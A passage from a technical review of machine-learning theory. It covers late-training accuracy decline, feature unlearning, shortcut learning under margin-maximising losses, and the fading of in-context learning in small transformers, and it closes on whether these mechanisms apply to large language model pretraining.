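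The other measure is the number of correlation traps. To find them, Prakash and Martin randomly shuffle the entries of W. If the entries are not too unequal in size, the eigenvalues of the shuffled matrix should stay below a limit known from random matrix theory,

λ₊ = σ²(1 + √(M/N))²,

where σ is the spread of the entries and M is the number of columns. A trap is an eigenvalue well above this limit.

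Shuffling destroys any pattern in how the weights are arranged but keeps their values, so a trap mostly reflects unusually large weights. One is enough, because a matrix's largest singular value is at least as large as its largest entry. The first layer of the MNIST network has 200 × 784 weights with a starting spread of about 0.165. If the spread had stayed the same, any weight larger than about 7 would have produced a trap. After the fall, the largest weight had magnitude 14.8.

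The MNIST network had no traps while it was memorising. After its test accuracy fell, it averaged 7.5 in the first layer and one in the second. The later papers also list none at peak test accuracy, except that one table in the 2025 paper lists one in each layer, contradicting another table in that paper. The control with weight decay ended with two traps in the first layer and one in the second, although its test accuracy had barely dropped, so traps can appear without a collapse.

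Prakash and Martin replaced individual traps with random vectors to test whether traps affect predictions. Some replacements had almost no effect. Many of the others lowered test accuracy further, so those traps were useful to the network. The paper calls a trap "harmful" if replacing it changes test accuracy in either direction, so the label does not identify the traps that caused the decline.

The MNIST network shows the clearest damage. After its test accuracy fell, it classified almost every input of random noise as a 5, and tended to do the same with digits whose pixels had been scrambled. Replacing one first-layer trap greatly reduced this bias. But traps usually came back when training continued, so something in training keeps producing them, and the shuffling test cannot identify what it is. Prakash and Martin also found many traps in two open-weight language models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b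 and gpt-oss-120b, but acknowledge that this does not show that the models are overfitted.

Their measurements on modular addition show in more detail what happened to the generalising solution, which relies on waves of a few frequencies, as Gromov's did. At the peak, six frequencies made up 89% of the power in the matrix that encodes the input numbers, but only 12% after the fall. Prakash and Martin call this catastrophic forgetting. However, they also averaged the logits over all sums to isolate the part that depends only on how far an answer is from the correct one. After the fall, this part still had the same six main frequencies, and the strongest had 48 times as much power as before. The rule therefore seems to be intact, but contributions that vary from sum to sum now outweigh it on about 40% of the test set.

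### A theory in which features are learned and then lost

Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, analyse a network whose test error first falls and then rises under gradient flow with no penalty. The network is

f(x) = (1/m) Σ_i a_i σ(w_i·x),

with m neurons. Both layers train on the square loss, but each w_i always has length 1. The inputs are Gaussian with d dimensions, and the targets are φ(u·x) plus random noise of variance τ². The network therefore has to discover one relevant direction, u. The number of examples n, the dimension and the width are all large, with n/(md) fixed. In their main illustration this ratio is 0.3, so there are about three times as many weights as examples.

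Montanari and Urbani treat the error on each example as a Gaussian random function of the weights with the correct mean and covariance, and then use equations from statistical physics. Their analysis is not a full proof, but in simulations, real two-layer networks trained with minibatches followed the predicted curves well.

Suppose every a_i starts at a constant size that does not depend on m. Training then has a fast and a slow part:

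- At times of order 1, the neurons turn toward u, and training and test error fall together. If the neurons have the right shape (σ = φ), the error approaches τ²/2, which is the lowest possible on new data.
- At times of order m, the a_i grow until they are of order √m. The network then fits the noise in its training labels, and its test error rises.

In between, test error stays roughly constant while the a_i slowly grow.

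Fitting random noise requires neurons that point in many different directions. Their contributions partly cancel, so the sum is only about √m times the size of one contribution. The network divides this sum by m, so each a_i must be of order √m to produce an output of ordinary size.

This growth also explains why the network loses the feature. Let v be the component of each neuron along u. The part of the output that is linear in u·x is proportional to a·v, which must stay at an ordinary size to match the target, so when a grows to √m, v has to shrink to about 1/√m. The quadratic part is proportional to a·v², so it also shrinks to about 1/√m, and higher-order parts shrink even faster. The network keeps only the linear part of the rule it had learned. Montanari and Urbani call this feature unlearning. In one of their examples, with τ = 0.3, their formulas give a test error of 0.045 after feature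 learning and roughly 0.13 to 0.15 at the end.

The initialization scale determines whether the network first finds a good solution that it can later lose. If the a_i are already of order √m at the start, the network is lazy. It fits the best linear approximation to the target within a time of order 1/m and never learns the rest. It then fits the noise at times of order 1 if the starting a_i are above a threshold. Otherwise it fits the noise only at times of order m, once the a_i have grown.

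Montanari and Urbani also prove, without the Gaussian approximation, that overfitting cannot start immediately. For a bounded activation function and a_i that start at a constant size, the gap between test and training error is at most of order (1 + t)²/√m at time t. The gap therefore stays small until about t = m^{1/4}, which is 10 time units for 10,000 neurons if we ignore constants. The approximate theory predicts that overfitting takes on the order of 10,000 time units. In both cases, wider networks overfit later, as long as the amount of data grows with the width.

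### Whether implicit bias is the cause

Montanari and Urbani's network gets worse because the early solution leaves some training error, which gradient flow continues to reduce. If the labels had no noise and σ = φ, the early solution would fit the training data exactly and gradient flow would stop there. With noise, the late solution has a lower training loss than the early one, so minimising the loss favours the switch. Implicit bias explains the delay, since gradient flow from small a_i reaches the simple solution long before the complicated one.

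The theory does not explain the MNIST runs, which go through the phases in a different order. Prakash and Martin's network started with large weights and memorised its data before it generalised. As in the theory, though, its weights kept growing during the decline. In a variant of the experiment with differently scaled weights, the average norm rose from 16.8 to 27.6 between the generalising phase and the decline, while average test accuracy fell from 89% to 62%.

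Label noise probably did not cause the decline. Prakash and Martin added no errors to the labels, and the MNIST network had already fitted every training label before its test accuracy peaked. The modular addition labels contain no errors.

Softmax collapse cannot have affected the MNIST network, which used the square loss and double precision. The transformer runs are harder to judge because Prakash and Martin used mixed precision for the GPT-2-style model and do not give the loss for either transformer. If they used standard cross-entropy, rounding could have contributed, as it did in Barron and colleagues' runs.

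The optimizer is a more likely explanation for the MNIST result. Under gradient flow on the square loss, the distance the weights can still move shrinks with the remaining loss. But Adam rescales small gradients, so a weight whose gradient keeps pointing the same way moves by about the learning rate at each step, until the gradient becomes as small as the constant ε = 10⁻⁸. A tiny training error can therefore still cause large changes over millions of steps. All the first-layer weights started between −0.29 and 0.29, and one reached −14.8. At a learning rate of 0.0005, a weight can move that far in about 30,000 steps.

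Minibatches probably add to this, because gradients vary between batches and one larger gradient can cause an unusually large step, as in the spikes that Liu and colleagues studied. Adam's role in that process does not depend on the softmax.

The small training set lets the weights change a lot without any loss of training accuracy, because the MNIST network has 199,210 parameters and has to match only 10,000 target values, ten for each image. Most of the solutions that fit these values equally well probably generalise worse than the one at the peak. Weight decay of 0.01 would limit the movement by pulling unneeded weights back toward zero, which fits the control run. However, a small training set cannot be the whole explanation if the GPT-2-style model declined for the same reason, since that model trained on about half a million facts.

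Prakash and Martin did not vary the size of the training set, and in 2025 they listed other optimizers among the things still to test. The MNIST result is evidence that Adam with minibatches can lose a good solution without a penalty, but not that gradient descent would. Repeating the run with full-batch gradient descent and recording the training loss would test whether gradient descent does too. If test accuracy stayed at its peak once the loss was close to zero, the decline in the original run would be due to Adam or the minibatches.

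## Does margin maximisation remove shortcut features learned early?

A shortcut feature predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. In Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs, most waterbirds appear in front of water, so a classifier can get most of them right from the background alone. Networks often learn such features early. Margins keep growing long afterwards under cross-entropy, and whether this growth removes a shortcut depends mostly on the training examples in which the shortcut predicts the wrong label.

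### When some examples contradict the shortcut

Suppose a stable feature x₁ always equals the label y = ±1. A shortcut x₂ equals 3y in 95% of the examples (the majority) and −3y in the other 5% (the minority). A linear classifier w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has a margin of w₁ + 3w₂ on the majority and w₁ − 3w₂ on the minority, so the average exponential loss is

L = 0.95e^{−w₁−3w₂} + 0.05e^{−w₁+3w₂}.

Starting from zero weights, gradient descent first moves in the direction (1, 2.7). The shortcut is wrong in 5% of the examples, but it is three times as large as the stable feature, so its weight grows faster. Under gradient flow, the weight then changes at the rate

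dw₂/dt = 3e^{−w₁}(0.95e^{−3w₂} − 0.05e^{3w₂}).

This is zero when e^{6w₂} = 19, or w₂ = ln(19)/6 ≈ 0.49, whatever the value of w₁. At that point, the few minority examples have such a large loss that they pull the shortcut weight down as hard as the majority pulls it up. Both groups still push w₁ upward, and it grows roughly like ln(0.44t):

| Time | w₁ | w₂ | Majority margin | Minority margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
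| 1 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 1.8 | −1.0 |
| 7.6 | 1.47 | 0.49 | 2.9 | 0 |
| 100 | 3.8 | 0.49 | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| 10⁶ | 13.0 | 0.49 | 14.5 | 11.5 |

The late drift makes the stable feature outweigh the shortcut but does not remove the shortcut. From time 7.6 onward the classifier gets every example right, and the direction of its weights approaches (1, 0), the maximum-margin solution. But the shortcut weight stays at 0.49, so the classifier gets (1, −30), an input with an unusually strong shortcut, wrong until time 5.7 million.

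How much of the shortcut remains depends on the loss function. With the logistic loss, the shortcut weight rises to about 0.8 before falling back toward 0.49, because a badly misclassified example produces a smaller gradient than it does under the exponential loss. The square loss removes the shortcut because the only exact fit is (1, 0), so any weight left on the shortcut causes training error. Gradient flow on ½(f − y)² raises the shortcut weight to about 0.26, then brings it below 0.01 by time 19.

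### When every example agrees with the shortcut

If x₁ = y and x₂ = 3y in every training example, each example is equivalent to the input (1, 3) with the label +1. The weights of a linear classifier that starts at zero move along (1, 3), which is also the direction with the largest L2 margin, so they never turn. Later training makes the classifier more confident but doesn't change its predictions. If the shortcut is reversed, giving the input (1, −3) with the label +1, the score is proportional to 1 − 9, so the classifier gets this input wrong throughout training.

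A diagonal linear network relies more on the shortcut as it trains. Its weights are w₁ = 2α² sinh(s) and w₂ = 2α² sinh(3s), where s is the accumulated loss, so the ratio w₂/w₁ = 1 + 2cosh(2s) starts at 3 and grows without limit. The network approaches the L1 maximum-margin solution, which uses only the shortcut. Even the L∞ solution, which weights both features equally, misclassifies the reversed input, giving it a score proportional to 1 − 3. Maximising any of these margins favours the shortcut because it is the larger feature and no training example contradicts it.

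### When the classifier can memorise the exceptions

Real inputs also contain details that are unique to each example, and a classifier can use them to fit the minority. Suppose there are 100 examples, five of them in the minority, and each minority example has its own noise feature that equals 10y in that example and zero in all others. A weight of 1 on the stable feature and 0 on the shortcut still gives every example a margin of 1, with a squared norm of 1. Weights of 0.24 on the stable feature, 0.25 on the shortcut and 0.15 on each noise feature also give every example a margin of 1, but with a squared norm of only 0.24.

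A new minority example does not share the memorised noise, so its margin is 0.24 − 0.76 = −0.52. Under gradient flow from zero weights, the classifier misclassifies such examples from the start, with growing confidence. The shortcut weight no longer settles at 0.49, because the noise features reduce the loss on the minority examples and so shrink their gradient on that weight. All the weights eventually grow like log t, and this late drift makes the shortcut permanent.

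With k minority examples, noise features of size r and a shortcut of size B, the maximum-margin solution gets new minority examples wrong when

r² > 4k/(1 − 1/B²).

For B = 3 and five minority examples, r must exceed about 4.7. With weaker noise, the solution still gives the shortcut some weight, but the stable feature outweighs it.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved a more general version in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. In their data, the stable feature equals y, the shortcut equals By or −By, and each example also has its own Gaussian noise vector. The theorem applies if the number of minority examples, k, is less than a tenth of the n examples, the input dimension d is at least a constant times k log(3n), and B is at least a constant times √(d/k). With high probability, the L2 maximum-margin classifier then relies more on the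 shortcut than on the stable feature, and its accuracy on new minority examples is at most 50%.

The proof compares the shortest weight vectors of both kinds. To fit the minority examples, it multiplies each one's noise vector by its label, adds up the results, and uses a multiple of the sum as weights. This raises each minority example's margin in proportion to d, but changes the other margins only by random amounts that grow like √d. In high dimensions, the classifier can therefore memorise the minority examples with little effect on the majority.

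Earlier explanations often attributed shortcuts to overparameterization, or assumed that the shortcut adds information that the stable feature lacks. The theorem can hold without either condition, even when there are fewer input dimensions than examples and the stable feature alone could bring the loss to zero.

### What the shortcut experiments measured

Puli and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with 300 inputs and B = 10. The shortcut agreed with the label in 90% of the training examples and 10% of the test examples. Training accuracy reached 100%, but test accuracy was still below 40% after 50,000 epochs, when the training loss was around 10⁻⁹. Accuracy was about 90% on test examples where the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% on the rest. A two-layer network with 200 hidden units, trained on 3,000 examples with 100 inputs, stayed below 50% test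 accuracy for 40,000 epochs.

The theorem probably does not explain the linear run. That dataset has about 100 minority examples, and each noise vector has a squared length of about 300, below the threshold of about 400 from the formula above. The shortcut classifier constructed in the proof therefore has a squared norm of about 4k/d ≈ 1.3, larger than the 1 needed by a classifier that uses only the stable feature. The true threshold should be even higher, because the formula ignores the disturbance that memorised noise causes on other examples.

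The L2 maximum-margin solution for this dataset therefore probably relies mostly on the stable feature, and the classifier had not reached it after 50,000 epochs. If so, the run shows how long an early solution can last when only logarithmic drift moves the classifier away from it. Alternatively, the optimizer may have mattered, since Adam can favour a different margin from gradient descent.

Another of their experiments used 800 inputs, which is above the threshold, and AdamW with a weight decay of 10⁻⁸. Test accuracy was about 50%, and stronger weight decay lowered it. Puli and colleagues explain this by noting that the shortcut needs a smaller weight than the stable feature to produce the same output, so a tighter limit on the weights favours it. Weight decay can therefore strengthen a shortcut, even though it ends the early solution in many grokking experiments.

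### Losses that limit the margin

The remedy that Puli and colleagues propose is to make the margins equal. In the two-feature example without noise, the majority margin w₁ + 3w₂ equals the minority margin w₁ − 3w₂ only if w₂ = 0. They proved that if there are fewer inputs than examples, a classifier with the same positive margin on every training example uses only the stable feature. They then tested four losses that fall until the margin reaches a chosen size and rise beyond it:

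- σ-damp applies the logistic loss to the margin after multiplying it by a factor that shrinks as the margin grows.
- σ-stitch follows the logistic loss up to a threshold u, then runs back along the same curve.
- Marg-log adds λ log(1 + f²) to the logistic loss, where f is the network's output.
- Spectral decoupling adds λf². Pezeshki and others had proposed it earlier for a different reason.

Marg-log and spectral decoupling are explicit regularizers, and the other two methods change the loss itself. On the linear task, models trained with any of the four losses reached perfect or nearly perfect test accuracy within 5,000 epochs. Each example's loss is lowest at the same margin, so the exact solution uses only the stable feature, as it does under the square loss.

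Puli and colleagues also tested the losses on Waterbirds, on CelebA (where the classifier predicts whether a celebrity's hair is blond and gender is the shortcut) and on CivilComments (where it detects toxic comments and mentions of demographic groups are the shortcut). They measured accuracy on the worst group, where a group is a combination of label and shortcut:

| Training | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
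| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy, tuned with group labels | 72.8% | 70.8% | 60.1% |
| Four margin losses, tuned with group labels | 79.4–82.8% | 75.9–80.5% | 67.8–69.9% |
| Cross-entropy, tuned without group labels | 57.5% | 69.1% | 60.7% |
| Four margin losses, tuned without group labels | 70.3–76.7% | 74.5–78.7% | 65.6–67.8% |

The margin losses improved worst-group performance on all three datasets, but each figure averages only two runs. All runs used Adam with tuned weight decay and early stopping, so they do not isolate the implicit bias of gradient descent.

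The theorem about equal margins does not explain these gains either, because the networks had more parameters than examples. In the example with private noise features, the solution with the smaller norm also gives every training example a margin of exactly 1 but still relies on the shortcut, so equal margins don't rule out a shortcut when a network can memorise the exceptions. Puli and colleagues acknowledge that many solutions with equal margins exist in this case, and suggest that weight decay helped to select good ones.

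On CelebA, worst-group accuracy under ordinary cross-entropy varied by more than 20 points with the learning rate and weight decay. The best model came from epoch 13 of a run with large values of both, when the training loss was still around 0.4. Puli and colleagues argue that these settings kept the margins from growing. In that run, at least, stopping early worked better than training longer.

### When the shortcut is simpler than the real rule

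In the examples so far, the shortcut is the larger feature, but it can also be the simpler one. Puli and colleagues cite a proof by Shah and others from 2020 that neural networks learn a linear function before a nonlinear one in the first epoch of training. This is a form of simplicity bias, which also appears when networks start from small weights. Puli and colleagues point out that this bias explains why a network prefers the shortcut early in training, but not why it fails to learn the better feature later.

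Deng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation*, worked out which feature comes first in a two-layer convolutional network whose units cube their inputs. Training uses gradient descent on the logistic loss. If the stable feature has strength β_c, the shortcut has strength β_s, and the two agree in a fraction a of the examples, the network learns the shortcut first when

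β_c³ < β_s³(2a − 1).

If the shortcut is three times as strong as the stable feature and agrees with it in 95% of the examples, the right side is 24 times the left. If the two features agree in only half of the examples, the shortcut receives no gradient at the start. The theorem covers training only until the network has learned the shortcut, when it has barely started to learn the stable feature.

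For example, we can train the cubic classifier f(x) = u₁³x₁ + u₂³x₂ with the exponential loss on the 95% and 5% data, without noise features. If both weights start at 0.01, the shortcut weight u₂³ levels off near 0.49 at about time 12, and the stable feature's weight u₁³ overtakes it at about time 60. An early lead in this kind of network can be permanent when there is only one training example, but here the minority examples keep increasing u₁ until it catches up with u₂.

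### A shortcut that hides a nonlinear rule

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, studied a harder case, where the true rule is nonlinear. Each input is a list of d values of +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two values differ, which no linear classifier can detect. The third value agrees with the label except in a fraction λ of the examples. They trained both layers of a ReLU network on the logistic loss without a regularisation penalty, using fresh examples in every minibatch so that the network could not memorise any.

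For large d, the network provably classifies almost all majority examples correctly and almost all minority examples wrongly, even after it has seen enough data to learn the rule if there were no shortcut. While the network's output is small, the weights for the shortcut and the rule both grow exponentially, but the shortcut has a head start of roughly √d. A ReLU neuron learns the rule only from inputs whose first two values decide whether the neuron is active. As the shortcut weight grows, such inputs become rare, and the signal for the rule becomes exponentially small.

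The theorem requires λ to be much smaller than 1/log d, so that the minority almost disappears as d grows. If λ is fixed, the shortcut weight stops growing once its margin reaches about

γ = ln((1 − λ)/λ),

which is ln 19 ≈ 2.9 for λ = 0.05. This is the same balance between majority and minority as in the two-feature example. It gives a margin twice as large here because, before the network learns the rule, the logistic loss pulls almost equally hard on all badly misclassified examples.

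In simulations with d = 100 and a large enough λ, the shortcut weights rose and then fell, and some neurons began to learn the rule around step 500. The network eventually classified both groups correctly. Other neurons still carried the shortcut, but the rule outweighed it.

For a simplified model with one neuron, LaBonte and Muthukumar derived the time at which the rule overtakes the shortcut. If the weight for the rule has size s₀ when the shortcut weight levels off, this time is about

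ln(√γ/s₀) / (2λ(1 − λ)γ).

With s₀ = 0.001, the formula gives 27 time units for a minority of 5%, 84 for 1% and 570 for 0.1%. A smaller minority delays the switch but doesn't prevent it, so a run of ordinary length might end before the rule takes over. The formula ignores how the growing rule affects the margins, and there is still no proof for the whole network.

The network switches from the shortcut to the rule because it gets the minority examples wrong while it relies on the shortcut, and gradient descent is still reducing that error. The drift toward larger margins does not cause the switch and could only increase the rule's advantage afterwards. If the network trained repeatedly on a small fixed dataset, it might fit the minority examples by memorising their noise, which would remove the error that drives the switch.

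### Colour first, digits later

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, observed a similar order on coloured MNIST digits, where the network learned colour quickly and the digit class became dominant only later. The label was whether the digit was at least 5, and colour agreed with the label in 90% of images. Colour accounted for about 25% of the variation between images and the digit class for about 17%.

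Colour stayed dominant when strong random noise was added to the images. This fits the two-feature example, in which stronger noise makes the exceptions easier to memorise. The network may have used the noise to fit the digits with the wrong colour, leaving little error from which to learn their shapes.

Batch size also mattered. In a comparison with weaker noise, full-batch training and training on batches of 128 both reached 100% training accuracy and near-zero loss. After full-batch training, the parameter gradients for individual images still separated mainly by colour, whereas after minibatch training they separated by digit class. Test accuracy was 97.1% with full-batch training and 98.1% with minibatches, but the test images had the same link between colour and label as the training images, so these numbers are a weak measure of how much each network relied on colour.

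Li and colleagues explain this difference by modelling each training example as a player that chooses between pushing the network toward colour and pushing it toward shape. In their model, full-batch gradient descent ends up relying on colour and minibatch training on shape. The model assumes the square loss and separate groups of neurons for the two features, so it does not involve drift toward larger margins. Both the theory and the comparison suggest that the late change came from minibatch noise, and that full-batch gradient descent might have kept relying on colour.

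To look for separate groups of neurons, they retrained only the last layer of a trained network, once to predict the digit class and once to predict colour, with an L1 penalty that favours using few neurons. Of the 32 neurons in the last hidden layer, three carried the digit class and one carried colour. The network had kept the colour shortcut in its weights, as in the XOR simulations.

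## Can these biases explain why in-context learning fades in small transformers?

In the coloured-digit experiment, a network moved late in training from a poor rule to a better one. Small transformers can do the reverse, moving from in-context learning (answering from examples in the input) to in-weights learning (answering from associations stored in the weights during training). Only in-context learning works for associations the network has not seen in training, so a network that loses it becomes less general, even if it answers every training question correctly throughout.

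### How the ability rises and falls

Singh and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on images of handwritten characters from 1,600 classes, with 20 images per class. Each training sequence contained eight labelled images and a ninth to classify. Three of the eight came from the same class as the ninth, so the network could copy their label. Each class also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could instead memorise each class's label.

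Training used cross-entropy, Adam and batches of 32 for up to 5 × 10⁷ steps. There are about 10²⁷ possible sequences, so the same one hardly ever appeared twice. But the network had to classify each of the 32,000 images about 50,000 times, so it had many chances to memorise their labels.

In the test of in-context learning, two classes were given the labels 0 and 1 at random in each sequence, and only the network's scores for 0 and 1 were compared, so guessing gives 50%. In the test of in-weights learning, the class of the ninth image was left out of the context. Without any regularizer, accuracy on the in-context test rose to a peak, then slowly declined, while accuracy on the in-weights test slowly increased. Training accuracy was 100%, and the training loss kept falling. An earlier experiment with the same set-up had stopped after 500,000 steps, before in-context accuracy peaked.

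In-context learning declined more gradually in wider networks and when there were more classes, so that the network saw each one less often. Depth had no consistent effect. An L2 penalty on the weights slowed the decline, and some penalty strengths prevented it for the whole run. With penalties above 10⁻⁴, in-context learning still faded.

### A model in which fading needs a penalty

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization During In-Context Learning*, reproduced the fading in a smaller network, a one-layer transformer, but only with a penalty on its weights. They trained it with minibatch gradient descent and cross-entropy. Each item was a random vector labelled +1 or −1, and the context contained 100 labelled items, including a copy of the one to classify. In-context learning faded when they penalised the attention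 weights, which look up the copy, more heavily than the fully connected layers, which can memorise labels.

They explain this with a model in which the two strategies simply add up. The logit for the correct label is w + φ, where w is the strength of the in-context answer and φ is the memorised part. Once the network reliably finds the copy, the loss is approximately c₃e^{−w}, where c₃ is the average of e^{−φ} over the training items. With an L2 penalty of strength λ on w, gradient flow gives

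dw/dt = c₃e^{−w} − λw.

Without the penalty, the right side is always positive, so w keeps growing, but ever more slowly. With the penalty, w settles where we^w = c₃/λ. This settling point falls as the network memorises its data and c₃ shrinks, because memorisation leaves less loss for w to reduce. The gradient that increases w then weakens, while the penalty keeps shrinking w. For λ = 0.001, w settles at about 5.2 when c₃ is 1, 3.4 when it is 0.1, 1.7 when it is 0.01 and 0.6 when it is 0.001.

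The process is slow because in-context learning also reduces the gradient for memorising. At w = 5.2, the network memorises roughly 190 times more slowly than it would without the in-context answer.

Nguyen and Reddy's penalty causes in-context learning to fade, whereas the penalty in Singh and colleagues' experiments prevented fading. These findings are compatible because Nguyen and Reddy's penalty acted mainly on attention, while Singh and colleagues' acted on almost all the weights. When Singh and colleagues penalised only the attention layers, in-context learning still faded, but penalising only the fully connected layers or only the image encoder reduced the fading. However, Nguyen and Reddy's mechanism cannot explain the fading in Singh and colleagues' default run, which had no penalty to shrink w.

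### Fading while the in-context weight grows

Nguyen and Reddy conclude that, without a penalty, in-context learning would not fade because w would keep growing. Their conclusion also requires the memorised part to stay smaller than w on the test inputs, which might not happen.

For example, suppose the score on a training item is w + u³. The single weight w gives the in-context answer, and u³ stands in for a memorising network with three layers. With the exponential loss and no penalty, gradient flow gives

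dw/dt = e^{−(w+u³)}, du/dt = 3u²e^{−(w+u³)}.

If w starts at 0 and u at 0.1, dividing one equation by the other gives 1/u = 10 − 3w, so the in-context weight w can never exceed 10/3, while u³ grows without bound. At time 5, w is 1.8 and u³ is only 0.01. Both reach 3.1 at about time 39, and by time 1,000 w is 3.2 and u³ is 8.6. If the context and the stored label disagree, the network predicts the context's label before time 39 and the stored label afterwards. No weight shrinks during this change, and the network classifies the training item correctly throughout.

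Adding a penalty (λ/2)(w² + u²) to the loss gives these outcomes from the same starting weights:

| Penalty λ | Final w | Final u³ | Answer when context and memory disagree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | approaches 3.3 | grows without bound | from memory |
| 0.01 | 0.18 | 6.1 | from memory |
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 0 | from the context |

The weak penalty shrinks the in-context weight, as in Nguyen and Reddy's model. The strong penalty preserves in-context learning, as in Singh and colleagues' experiments, because it removes u before u can grow.

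Singh and colleagues infer from their L2 results that the in-context solution has the smaller weight norm, but the example shows that this does not necessarily follow. At λ = 0.1, another solution, with u³ ≈ 3.6 and w ≈ 0.2, has both a lower loss and a smaller squared norm (2.4 instead of 3.0). Training does not reach it because u starts too small. A penalty can therefore preserve in-context learning even when memorising would need smaller weights.

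The example works only if the memorising part is the deeper one. If the in-context answer were the cube and memory were the single weight, the in-context answer would outweigh memory instead. If both were single weights, they would grow at the same rate and neither would overtake the other. In a 12-layer transformer, both strategies can use several layers, so the example shows only that fading without a penalty is possible.

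Singh and colleagues' tests do not settle whether the in-context part shrinks or is outweighed. Their main test compares only the logits for labels 0 and 1, so the model cannot choose a stored label such as 23. A fall to chance must therefore mean that the in-context signal has weakened or that other contributions to those two logits have outweighed it. In a second test, two familiar classes swap labels, so copying from the context gives 100% accuracy and relying on memory gives 0%. With fixed image features and 12,800 classes, accuracy on this second test rose above 50% and then fell, while accuracy on the main test had not yet declined. Both outweighing and gradual shrinkage of the in-context signal would produce this order. Distinguishing them would require measuring the in-context and memorized contributions to the logits separately.

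### What an implicit-bias explanation has to show

If the drift toward larger margins explains the fading, the in-weights solution should have the larger normalized margin. However, Lyu and Li's theorem does not cover transformers with softmax attention, because they are not homogeneous. The explanation could instead rest on a weaker requirement, that strengthening the in-weights answer lowers the loss faster than strengthening the in-context answer. The falling training loss in the experiment is not enough to show this, since growing logits lower the loss under either solution.

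Singh and colleagues suggest why memorising might have this advantage. Induction heads, attention circuits that find an earlier match and copy what came after it, may be responsible for in-context learning. Their softmax attention always gives some weight to items that do not match. If the three matching images in a training sequence have an attention score 2 higher than the other five, they receive 82% of the attention, and the three images from the competing class receive 11%. The correct label then leads by only 0.71 times the output weight, so the network needs larger weights to reach a given margin. In-weights learning avoids this problem because it does not depend on finding a match.

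This imperfect matching reduces the margin that a given weight norm can achieve, but does not stop the margin from growing. If attention instead favoured a wrong image in some training sequences, larger output weights would increase the loss on those sequences, and in-context learning alone would have a best loss above zero. Memorising could reduce that loss, so the fading would not need a preference between solutions that fit equally well. The 100% training accuracy does not rule out such attention mistakes, since memory may already correct them.

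Singh and colleagues did not test their suggestion, but they did train networks on data that only one of the two strategies could solve. Comparing these networks' margins at equal weight norm would be a fairly direct test. The norm should also suit the optimizer. Adam can favour the L∞ margin over the L2 margin, so a correct ranking by L2 norm might not predict the late solution.

### Varying the loss, the optimizer and the precision

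Rounding is another possible cause of the fading. Singh and colleagues do not report the numerical precision of their runs. In one of Barron and colleagues' runs with Adam, softmax collapse began after about 1,250 steps, and Singh and colleagues trained for up to 40,000 times as many steps. The average training loss kept falling, so the softmax cannot have collapsed on every example, but collapse on some examples could still have affected the weights. Repeating the run with corrected cross-entropy would show whether in-context learning still fades.

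Transformers trained with the square loss show a similar kind of fading, so neither softmax collapse nor growing margins are necessary for it. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers on sequences of inputs x and noisy outputs y = t·x. The hidden vector t, called the task, came from a fixed set of M vectors. A network can estimate t from the examples by ridge regression (a linear fit with a small penalty), which works for any t. It can also store the M tasks and work out which one generated the sequence.

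With 16 to 128 stored tasks, the error on new tasks fell toward that of ridge regression and then rose as the transformers specialised in those tasks. With 362 or more, the transformers stayed close to ridge regression until training ended. Using the stored tasks gives a lower average error on the training distribution, so the loss itself favours the late solution. But in Singh and colleagues' task, both strategies can in principle classify every training sequence correctly.

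Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, found that in-context learning rises and then falls even in a network with fixed features. They worked out which polynomials a kernel method learns on the same regression task. It first learns to predict from the average of the training tasks, then learns a degree-three term that multiplies the new input by a sum of the earlier inputs weighted by their outputs. This term approximates ridge regression on the context. Higher-degree terms, learned later, pull the estimate toward the stored tasks.

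They confirmed this order by training networks with a frozen random first layer, using stochastic gradient descent on fresh data. Error on new tasks began to fall after roughly 10⁵ to 10⁶ training sequences and rose again after about 10⁷. Gradient descent's early preference for simple functions therefore explains why the general solution comes first, and the remaining training error explains why it fades. Their exact kernel fits used a small ridge penalty, which mostly holds back the higher-degree terms, so it would delay the fading rather than cause it.

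Turnbull and Simon also trained 12-layer transformers with Adam on sets of 256 tasks. The theory predicts that a network memorises by using the training tasks' deviations from a Gaussian distribution. When they adjusted the tasks to remove the fourth-order part of these deviations, the transformers kept generalising throughout training. When they reduced that part to 30% of its original size, the error on new tasks rose later than in the run with unadjusted Gaussian draws. All three runs used the same number of tasks, so the timing depended on finer statistics of the data.

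Neither the runs with frozen features nor Nguyen and Reddy's runs used Adam, so fading does not require Adam on these tasks. The optimizer could still matter in Singh and colleagues' experiment. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compared optimizers on a different problem, in which small transformers learned to move around a cycle. Networks trained with Muon and AdamW behaved differently from those trained with stochastic gradient descent, and weight decay of 0.1 or 0.2 did not improve generalisation with Muon.

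### Rival explanations

Singh and colleagues suspect that the two strategies compete for limited space in the vectors that carry information between layers. Wider networks kept in-context learning for longer, but width did not consistently help networks trained on data that required in-context learning.

Carroll and colleagues propose that training first favours a simple but less accurate solution, then a more complex, more accurate one. Their complexity estimates fit this account, but they borrow the trade-off from Bayesian statistics rather than derive it for gradient descent. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) argues for a similar trade-off and reports fading in a one-layer transformer that never forms induction heads, so a weakness specific to those heads cannot explain every case.

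## Do these mechanisms operate in large language model training?

The small transformers that lost in-context learning in Singh and colleagues' runs classified each training image about 50,000 times. A large language model reads most of its training text only once. It learns by next-token prediction: from the text so far, called the context, it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and it trains with cross-entropy. Its first and longest training stage, pretraining, differs from the settings of most implicit-bias theory in several ways:

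| The theory usually assumes | Pretraining usually involves |
| --- | --- |
| The same examples until the network fits them | One pass over mostly new text |
| One correct label for each input | Several possible next tokens |
| Gradient flow or full-batch gradient descent | Minibatches with Muon or an Adam-type optimizer |
| No weight penalty | Weight decay |
| A constant step size | A learning rate that rises briefly and then decays |
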